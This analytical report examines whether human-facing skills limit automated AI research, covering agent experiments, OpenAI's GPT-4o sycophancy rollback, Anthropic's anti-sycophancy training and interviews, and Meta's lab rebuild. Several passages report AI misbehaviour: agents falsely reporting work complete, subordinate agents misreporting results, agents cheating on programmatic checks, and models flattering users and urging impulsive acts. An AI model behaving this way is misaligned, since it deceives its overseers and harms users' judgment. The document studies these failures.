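| Failure | What happened | What was probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes a publishable result | The agents relied on artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings | Research taste |
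| Uncreative response to criticism | They narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment | Research taste, though the paper's authors disagree about the cause |
| Failure to start again | They made small corrections but never dropped a failing approach for a fresh one | Taste or reliability |
| Poor use of time and money | One stopped seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another rejection | Reliability |
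| Ignoring instructions | Both papers ran to a tenth page despite a nine-page limit | Reliability |

The researchers disagree about why the agents responded so poorly to criticism. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into an early belief or reasoned badly. None of them attributes it to a lack of skill in dealing with people. The criticism came mostly from AI reviewers, so the agents didn't need to read anyone's mood or defend their reputations.

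Of the agents' failures, poor writing came closest to a lack of skill in dealing with people. Both human reviewers found the papers very hard to follow, even after the organisers had asked the agents for a more readable version. Better writing would not have been enough, however, because the reviewers also rejected the choice of data and the reasoning, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. Clear papers may matter less inside an automated laboratory, where the next reader could be another agent with access to the code.

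During the work, the agents could not consult the researchers who wrote the original papers, so the experiment does not rule out that skill with people would have helped if such advice had been available. A human researcher who is stuck can ask a supervisor, and a good one may tell her to give up on an idea days before she would have done so herself. With access to an expert, the agents' success might have depended partly on asking good questions and noticing what the expert left unsaid. It might equally have depended on the expert's taste, which the conversation would only have passed on.

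The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Its core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The team acknowledges that its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the software around the model had caused the problems, the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did better in finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

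Whether these failures would slow a laboratory depends on how much of its progress comes from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be on the critical path. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a laboratory could work much faster with agents that would fail at NeurIPS. But someone still has to decide what to scale up, and a bad choice may waste months of computing.

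### Agents that check other agents

Research agents also had reliability problems in other tests. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reviews such tests, 641 of 849 failed runs with one kind of agent software (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts the failures on 100 research tasks into 45 patterns and identifies self-checking as the most promising place to intervene. One self-checking failure appeared in 82.5% of the analyses, although the four self-checking patterns made up only 14.1% of all recorded failures.

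Unreliable agents need all their work checked, but another agent can do the checking instead of a person. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which agents both did the research and checked it. For twelve weeks, from August to November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for papers and a set of chat rooms. Human operators set up the hardware, budgets and topics but were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected some of their own claims before publication.

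*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, reports how two AI judges scored 202 of the studies and similar human papers without knowing which were which. The agents' studies averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers. The human papers scored higher on novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). AI judges may share the agents' blind spots, so these gaps could be misleading. If the gaps are roughly right, rerunning the code is a good remedy for unreliability, and the agents' remaining weakness is choosing questions that matter.

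Scientists normally deal with people when they review papers, edit a journal or retract a claim. Agents did all of this among themselves, so at least some of the social work of research can be done without skill in dealing with people.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

These were all experiments set up for the purpose, but OpenAI has also published figures on ordinary work inside a laboratory. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

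The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher might have corrected a mistake, which would point to poor reliability, or chosen between two directions, which would point to a lack of taste. If the researcher supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, that might only mean the original request was incomplete. Interventions to settle something with another team would be evidence that dealing with people was an obstacle, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were.

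TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié* reports newer OpenAI figures on how often agents completed tasks without intervention. The share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours.

Between August and October, agents completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks on their own, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks involving software for running finished models. We would expect communication to have the lowest share if agents chiefly lacked skill in dealing with people. But this is weak evidence, because the task list, which OpenAI borrowed from Epoch AI, defines communication as covering findings, feedback, status and decisions. An agent can write a good status report without being able to persuade a reluctant colleague,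 and researchers probably write the delicate messages themselves.

Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Like the small favours at Anthropic, most of this contact was a way of getting technical help. High-level planning, however, is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce.

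### What people had done before the agents started

In every one of these experiments, people had made important choices before the first agent began work.

| Project | What people chose | What people provided | How the results were judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model supervising a strong one | The problem, both models and the starting hints | Three sets of test data, tuned earlier methods and about $18,000 | A program, with human checks for cheating |
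| Ten kinds of misbehaviour | The ten problems and their benchmarks | Chips, rules and the scoring system | A program and automated audits |
| Two unpublished papers | The research questions and budgets | $3,000 per question for model use, rented chips and reviewing tools | The authors of the original papers |
| Society of 936 agents | The general topics | Hardware and budgets | Other agents, and people who sorted the important results from the rest |

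Some of this preparation did require dealing with people. Kirgis and colleagues got money from two funders and persuaded researchers to share unpublished questions and then review the results. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers as competitors. But they needed these reviewers and competitors only to measure how good the agents were, and a laboratory that simply wanted the research could do without them. It would still need money and chips, but $18,000 is trivial for a company like Anthropic, and these projects, unlike the large training runs that produce a new model, had no need to wait for a new investor.

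Choosing a problem and building a fair test for it are harder to avoid, and may soon take longer than the research. Suppose people need 25 days to prepare a problem and agents need five days to solve it. Making the agents ten times faster would cut the total from 30 days to 25.5. Even if people prepare the next problem while the agents work on the current one, the laboratory gets only one result every 25 days. Wen and colleagues expect the design of good tests to replace ideas and experiments as the main bottleneck in safety research. Most of that design work is assembling data and closing loopholes, which takes technical judgment and very little skill in dealing with people.

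The data may still come from people. Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat model on more than 1.4 million comparisons in which people chose the reply they preferred from two. The 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 used came from simple templates and public datasets, so for some purposes a laboratory may need far fewer human answers than before. The agents in the April project learned from judgments about chat replies without questioning anyone. That works as long as the existing answers are a good guide to what people will want from the next model.

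## Learning from users: the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to help train a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was worse than the one it replaced because it had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that word for AI models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval, often by flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had plenty of data on what users liked but still misjudged what was good for them, so the case is a useful test of whether AI development depends on understanding people.

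### Five days in April

OpenAI described the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

The update changed only the later part of training. In this part, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

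The April version combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI had reason to think this signal would help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the new version, which use fixed sets of test questions and no live users, and the results looked good overall. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's expert testers also spent time talking to it, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody listed sycophancy as a problem, and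 some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on AI, but none of its release checks measured sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

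### Why the ratings misled OpenAI

A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply. A person who wants to leave his job may be delighted when ChatGPT tells him to resign tomorrow and regret resigning a month later, but he is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

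A hypothetical example shows how changes that each look safe can together do this. Suppose every reply gets one score for quality and another for user approval, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
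|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

If two teams each make a change that moves 30% of the weight to approval, each team will find in its own test that training still favours the frank reply. Once OpenAI combines the changes, training will favour flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but it says each change had looked beneficial by itself.

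The A/B test could not expose the mistake because it mostly measured approval again. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Exchanges that could seriously undermine a person's judgment were rare, between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 depending on the subject, but users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably.

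So OpenAI needed to know what the replies did for people after they had closed the chat. Learning this from users is human-facing work because it depends on whether they answer and how honestly. An experienced tester, however, can notice alone that a reply is flattering, and OpenAI's testers came close to doing so. The company had people with roughly the right judgment but no rule that let their doubts stop a release.

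Most of the remedies address that. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it also planned an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. None of this requires unusual skill with people, though the trial takes time.

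OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to put heavy weight on long-term user satisfaction. This could be slower than its other plan, because a laboratory that wants to know how people feel about a model after three months has to wait three months, however capable its AI is. If training the next model couldn't start without that answer, the wait would limit the pace of the whole AI research loop.

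The GPT-4o case suggests that learning from users usually doesn't delay the development of new models. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each by repeating the later part of training. This work can go on alongside the development of a new model. When the April update failed, OpenAI restored the previous version and investigated, and neither of its accounts of the episode mentions a delay to any later model.

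### AI in place of human raters

Laboratories had been looking for ways to reduce their dependence on human ratings long before this. Collecting them is slow, as Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat suggest, and raters can reward a reply for sounding good. An influential alternative came from Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and had a model apply it:

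1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The improved model writes two answers to each of a large number of prompts.
3. An AI rater reads a principle and chooses the answer that fits it better.
4. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts how good the rater would consider any new answer.
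5. The preference model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

This replaced only part of the raters' work. AI judged whether answers were harmless, but people still rated how helpful they were. People had also written the principles, so the AI rater did not have to discover the standard it applied.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applies the same idea to sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI had missed. In a million conversations from March and April 2026, the company found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier flagged Claude as sycophantic in 9% of them. The share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was also 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user did not.

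Anthropic chose to work on relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Its staff identified the ways people push back, such as supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and invented scenarios based on them. The model in training wrote two replies for each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier models had flattered someone. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the new model had written the flattering replies, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of this drop came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models.

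Some evidence from ordinary use also fits the stress test. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports on a later Anthropic study, in which Claude gave flattering replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's in the spring of 2026. By September, these had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. However, most participants had dropped out by then, and those who remained may have used Claude differently.

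Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on these scenarios without needing people to rate the replies. But it learned from users' conversations where Claude gave way and how people put pressure on it, and the test conversations were ones that users had shared through the feedback button. Users produced all of this in the course of using Claude, so Anthropic did not have to recruit anyone, ask questions or wait for answers.

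An AI rater might well have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a model could have graded a few thousand replies against that rule. A fault that nobody has thought of yet is harder to catch this way. OpenAI admits that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Once someone has noticed a problem and described it, AI can do most of the measuring and retraining.

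### Rewards that a program can check

A laboratory can train a model in some skills without a human or another AI judging its output. A program can check the model's answer to a mathematical problem against the known one, or run its code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, rewarding it for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format.

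R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic. For other tasks, it added reward models trained on human preferences. DeepSeek needed these reward models only when it wanted a model that people would enjoy using.

Programs can check the results of much AI research, including most of the projects that Anthropic's agents ran alone. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so agents sometimes cheat on these checks, and the same weakness ruined the thumbs-up signal. But a false score in an experiment is easier to expose, because a researcher can rerun the code on new data the same afternoon, whereas flattery may cause harm weeks later to someone the researchers will never meet.

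### Interviews conducted by AI

Ratings and conversations still leave out what people do with a model's advice, so a laboratory that wants to know has to ask them. Anthropic (2025) has automated much of this work with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people in writing. Staff set the research questions, Claude drafts an interview plan, and the staff edit it. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Researchers analyse the transcripts with AI tools.

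For the first test, Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdworking platforms. Later in December 2025 it invited Claude.ai users in general, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Even at ten minutes each, one human interviewer working eight hours a day would have needed more than six years to interview them all. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

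| Study | When people took part | Participants | What Anthropic says about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2025 | 1,250 | A trial of the tool; the company released the transcripts |
| Claude.ai users | December 2025 | 80,508 | It informs how the company builds Claude |
| Monthly survey on work | From April 2026 | A small random sample each month | It will feed economic research and improve models and services |
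| Wellbeing | March and September 2026 | 2,192, then 624 | The company is testing a new product feature |

The interviews revealed things that ratings would not have captured. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some turned out to want more time with their families. One respondent in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of a friend while their friendship was strained, because Claude seemed to understand. The respondent later regretted this because the friendship ended, but might have given each of those conversations a thumbs-up.

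Users also want incompatible things. Of those interviewed, 10.8% worried that AI is too agreeable, and 11.7% that it is too restricted. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Interviews can reveal conflicts that an average approval score would hide, but someone still has to decide which wish should count for more.

Self-reports have their own errors. In the first study, 65% of the professionals described AI's main role in their work as helping them with a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. When Anthropic looked at actual use of Claude, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. The two groups may have differed, or people may like to think they are in charge. Claude also can't see a face or hear a tone of voice in a written interview. All 80,508 participants were existing users who had found some value in the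 product.

On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the interviewer at 5 or more, and 97% gave similar marks for how well the conversation had captured their views. These figures show that people will put up with an AI interviewer and may even enjoy it. They are weak evidence that it learned what a good human interviewer would have learned, because a flattering interviewer would also get high ratings.

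It is unclear how far the interviews have changed a model. On its page about the tool, Anthropic says the results "help shape how we build Claude" but gives no example. The company says the large study reinforced the importance of existing work and raised new questions, which isn't the same as a change in training. Anthropic does name the models for one change, aimed at sycophancy in Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that change came from studying conversations rather than from the interviews.

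Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) went further by following the same people over time. It combined a survey and AI-run interviews with records of how participants used Claude. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to people's wellbeing. Those who used AI deliberately tended to have higher wellbeing, but the study can't show which caused which. Diario TI's *Anthropic* reports that, as a next step, the company is testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it and has Claude remember their preferences.

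The two surveys were six months apart, and the findings came out in December. Anthropic had trained and deployed Opus 4.7 by the end of April, soon after the first survey. Automation made the interviews quick, but it did not shorten the time needed to see how people's lives changed, and the company did not delay its models to wait for the findings.

### Simulated users

A laboratory could avoid that wait if AI could predict how users would respond. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a version of this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer as that person. On questions from a long-running American social survey, the model's answers matched the real people's answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks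 later.

That is impressive, but answering a survey question has little in common with using a product for months. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, so even a perfect simulation of their reactions would have supported releasing it. To be more useful than the trial, simulated users would have to predict later regret, and a laboratory could check those predictions only by following real people long enough to see whether they had any.

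The way people use ChatGPT also changes. OpenAI says that by the spring of 2025 people were asking it for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Simulated users built from year-old interviews would have asked too rarely for such advice, where flattery was dangerous. A laboratory would have to keep interviewing real people to keep its simulations up to date, though it might need fewer of them and could do the interviews alongside its research.

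Anthropic's invented relationship scenarios are a modest form of simulation that avoids some of these problems. They only have to reproduce the ways people put pressure on a model, not predict what anyone will think of a reply, because the constitution is the standard for which reply is better.

### A research model and a product

How much a laboratory needs users depends on what it wants the model to do. If the model only has to be better at AI research, the laboratory can judge it without users, by checking whether its code runs, whether its experiments hold up and whether the systems it trains improve. Choosing which experiments matter is harder to score, but it takes research taste, which the general public can't supply.

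A research model does have some users, the laboratory's own staff, and sycophancy toward them would also be a serious fault. A model that praises a researcher's bad hypothesis may waste weeks of computing. One chemical engineer in Anthropic's first set of interviews complained that AI changes its answer according to how the user phrases the question. But here the laboratory can test the model by proposing a hypothesis it knows to be false and seeing whether the model objects. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief was one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues' agents learned to reduce, using benchmarks and no users.

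One might object that laboratories sell much the same model as they use for research, so a fault that customers discover may also be a fault in the research tool. Millions of people will certainly try things that no tester thought of, so a laboratory without user feedback would probably take longer to find some weaknesses, especially outside the narrow skills that its tests cover. But a laboratory can collect this feedback while it trains the next model and correct most faults in the model's manner afterwards, as OpenAI did each time it updated GPT-4o.

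A product has no such answer key. Its earnings depend on whether people pay for it, trust it and keep using it, and they may take months to decide. AI can interview users, study their conversations and grade replies against a rule, but it can't decide for them. A laboratory can therefore use a model for research before the model is fit to sell. But it can't neglect its customers for long if it relies on their payments to buy computing power.

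## Hiring and managing researchers: Meta's rebuilding of its AI laboratory

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can pay for computing power from its existing business without selling AI models. In 2025 it planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres. Yet that spring its models fell behind those of its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded by hiring new researchers and reorganising the existing staff. Because Meta had plenty of money and hardware, the case is a fairly good test of whether hiring and management can delay the next model.

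### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, had done well on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to suit human preferences. Codersera (2025), in an article updated the following year, ranks the customised version second and the released one about 32nd.

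The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, did not come out that spring. Meta had planned to release it in April, but its engineers struggled to improve much on earlier versions, according to The Decoder. In May, SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some executives blamed the Llama 4 team and that Meta was considering management changes. Later that month, the company put its AI products under one leader and its work on Llama under two others, according to *Meta splits its AI team to speed up rollouts*.

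This arrangement lasted about a month. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the investment as a way of poaching Wang and some of his best staff. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division that put the company's model, research and product teams under Wang. In his memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, he named 11 new researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and said a new group would try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

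Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta was offering his staff $100 million each. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the recruits' peers earned. It also reported that some leaders at OpenAI had turned down a billion dollars. None of these figures comes from Meta. Altman had claimed that the offers were failing, but Fortune (2025) soon reported that four OpenAI researchers had accepted jobs at Meta. By October the company had hired more than 50 researchers from its competitors, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs amid ongoing reorganization* (Silberling, 2025). If 50 of them had each received SemiAnalysis's typical package, Meta would have paid $2.5 billion a year, less than 4% of what it planned to spend on data centres in 2025.

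Meta tried to acquire Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but both refused. It also had trouble keeping people. Important Llama researchers had already left for competitors before Meta created the new division, and Field's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* covers early departures from the division itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November. Codersera quotes him as saying later that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

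On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, which had a few thousand employees. It spared TBD Lab, the small group where many of the expensive recruits worked, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". People familiar with the cuts told Deccan Herald that Meta had built up its AI staff too quickly over three years. Five days after the cuts, Meta put Vishal Shah, who had run its virtual-reality project, in charge of AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). In March 2026 it created another AI engineering group, which does not report to Wang.

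Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as competitive with the leading models but not the best overall. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Life After Llama* notes that it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Meta admitted that the model was still behind in coding and in long tasks that an agent does alone, the skills a laboratory most needs to automate its research.

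### How much of the year was lost to hiring and management

About twelve months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. The founding memo of 30 June divides them unevenly.

| Period | Approximate length | What Meta was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 to the founding memo | 12 weeks | Working on Behemoth, reorganising and recruiting |
| Founding memo to Muse Spark | 40 weeks | Rebuilding its training methods while it hired, cut jobs and reorganised |
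| Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 | 13 weeks | Improving a model with a team and methods already in place |

*Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) says that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining stack, the software and methods for the first and largest part of training. Counting back from the release, this work began in early July 2025, about a week after the memo, so recruitment didn't have to finish before the engineering could start. If Meta could not have begun without its new leaders, hiring them delayed the model by at most the 12 weeks before the memo. Without that delay, the whole process would have taken 40 weeks instead of 52, making it 1.3 times as fast.

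Twelve weeks could overstate the delay caused by hiring, because Meta's engineers were still trying to rescue Behemoth for part of that time. It could also understate the delay, because some of the later 40 weeks may have gone into teaching newcomers how the company worked or settling who was in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that staff felt "whiplashed" by the rebuilding. But no public record shows how many days of training or research were lost as a result, and Meta still produced a competitive model within Zuckerberg's target of about a year. Muse Spark 1.1 took only three months more, which suggests that much of the delay was a one-off, although an update is usually a smaller job than a new model.

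Technical mistakes explain a good deal of the original failure. SemiAnalysis, as summarised in TBPN Digest (2025), blames two parts of Behemoth's design: its attention mechanism, which determines how a model relates parts of a text to one another, and its expert routing, which determines which of the model's specialised components process each piece of text. Meta had chosen both to suit very large pretraining runs, just as other laboratories were gaining more from reinforcement learning and from letting a model reason longer before answering. In mid-2025 Meta had no reasoning model, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all did. A manager could not have repaired Behemoth's design by being more persuasive, but one with better research taste might have changed it or stopped the project earlier.

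The executives who blamed the Llama 4 team may have been right, but they also had an interest in blaming someone else. The leaderboard affair is easier to attribute to people, since somebody at Meta decided to advertise a version that the public could not use. That decision damaged trust in the company's figures, but a different decision would not have made the models better.

The improvements in Muse Spark were technical too. Meta estimates that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute, thanks to changes in architecture, optimisation and choice of data. Meta extrapolated this estimate from small models, and outsiders can't check it. No one can tell either how much of the gain the old team would have made by itself, with another year of published research to draw on.

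Zuckerberg did need to hire people to get these methods quickly. The 11 recruits in his memo included Trapit Bansal, who had done early work at OpenAI on using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and Jack Rae, who had led pretraining for Google's Gemini. Laboratories keep much of this knowledge secret, so hiring someone who has it is often the fastest way to get it. Meta used persuasion and money to get technical expertise, but a laboratory with an AI system that could work out the same methods would not have to negotiate for it.

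### What managers of a training effort do

Many products can grow by letting each team add its own feature, but teams training a single model have to agree on one architecture and one mixture of data, and they share the same computers. Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects, draws on his experience running training projects and on private conversations with leaders at the top laboratories. He writes that a laboratory has only a few large pretraining runs a year, so a team that misses one may wait months for another chance to include its idea. Only a small group can make the final decisions about architecture and data, and he thinks adding people cannot speed this up.

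Much of a manager's work is deciding who gets computing power. Lambert gives figures for Tülu 3, a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that trained openly available models between July and November 2024. More than 20 people worked on it. They used between 100 and 600 processors at a time and evaluated about 1,000 versions of their models. At least 80% of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used one with 405 billion. Lambert still calls computing power the project's main bottleneck. R&D World cites a CNBC report that Meta's research and product teams were competing for computing resources before the October cuts.

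Managers also have to settle disputes about whose work goes into the model. Lambert warns against letting teams force their way into an important project, and against including someone's contribution just to keep that person happy. Giving in may make the model worse, but refusing means telling a colleague that several months of work will not be in it. If the manager handles that badly, the colleague may leave for a laboratory that pays more.

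Stopping a weak project requires judgment and tact. Some training runs are bound to fail, and Lambert advises managers not to overreact while a run is in trouble. They have to tell a temporary problem from a hopeless one, which takes research taste, and then persuade the team to drop a hopeless project and work on something else. The opposite mistake is to order a team to pursue a technical idea that its experiments don't support. Lambert wants the people who train the models to keep senior managers informed, because senior managers can move resources but depend on these people to learn whether the move has worked.

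His main advice is to keep the core team small enough to fit in one room. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 780 among 40. Wang gave much the same reason for the job cuts in his memo. Companies reduce the need to talk by dividing work into parts that can proceed separately. Lambert says this is easy for collecting data and building evaluations, but not for the central design decisions.

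The long gaps between Meta's releases made Lambert suspect that the company had not yet found the right culture for its talent and resources. He also thinks the hardest part of a training project is keeping everyone focused on one model for months. Meta changed the structure or leadership of its AI work at least five times between May 2025 and March 2026, which can't have made that easier. But a gap between releases is weak evidence of bad management, because a wrong technical decision can cause the same delay. Lambert's private sources may know things about the causes that his readers can't check.

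### Fewer employees, less management

A good reply to all this is that a laboratory needs to hire and manage people mainly because it employs people. An AI agent does not compare salaries, resent a rejected idea or threaten to join a competitor. If agents do most of the work, the laboratory can hire fewer people, and managers will have fewer quarrels to settle.

Anthropic gives an example of work that needed almost no extra staff. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 corrections that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken one person four years. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 48 engineers to do it in a month, and would first have had to recruit them or take them from other projects.

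Claude has also taken over part of Anthropic's code review and many of the small favours its staff used to ask of one another, so a manager no longer has to keep the most helpful person on the team from spending her week on everyone else's scripts.

This could cause problems. The employee who described the favours called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who rarely help one another may find it harder to compromise when they disagree about something important. Another employee said that on days when everything works, "nothing I do matters". If many researchers feel that way, keeping them motivated could become a larger part of a manager's job. These remarks come from two employees at one company, Anthropic, which has not reported that any project slowed down as a result.

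Anthropic expects that companies of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A company of 100 has at most 4,950 pairs of colleagues who might need to talk to each other, compared with about 50 million in a company of 10,000. Departments let large companies avoid most of those conversations, so the real reduction would be smaller, but still considerable.

Automated research would still need some management, because agents can propose far more experiments than a laboratory has the computing power to run. If ten people each direct a thousand agents, the agents don't have to get along, but the people still have to agree on what to train. Small trials can settle some of their disagreements. When no trial is informative enough to decide between, for example, two expensive designs, one person has to accept another's judgment or someone above them has to decide.

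### When a few experts direct many agents

The reply also has a weakness, because a laboratory may depend more on each expert if each one directs more agents. If 1,000 researchers contribute equally to a laboratory's output, it loses 0.1% of that output when one leaves. If 20 researchers with agents produce the same amount, one departure puts 5% at risk. Persuading a researcher to stay is then worth 50 times as much, although the laboratory has far fewer people to persuade.

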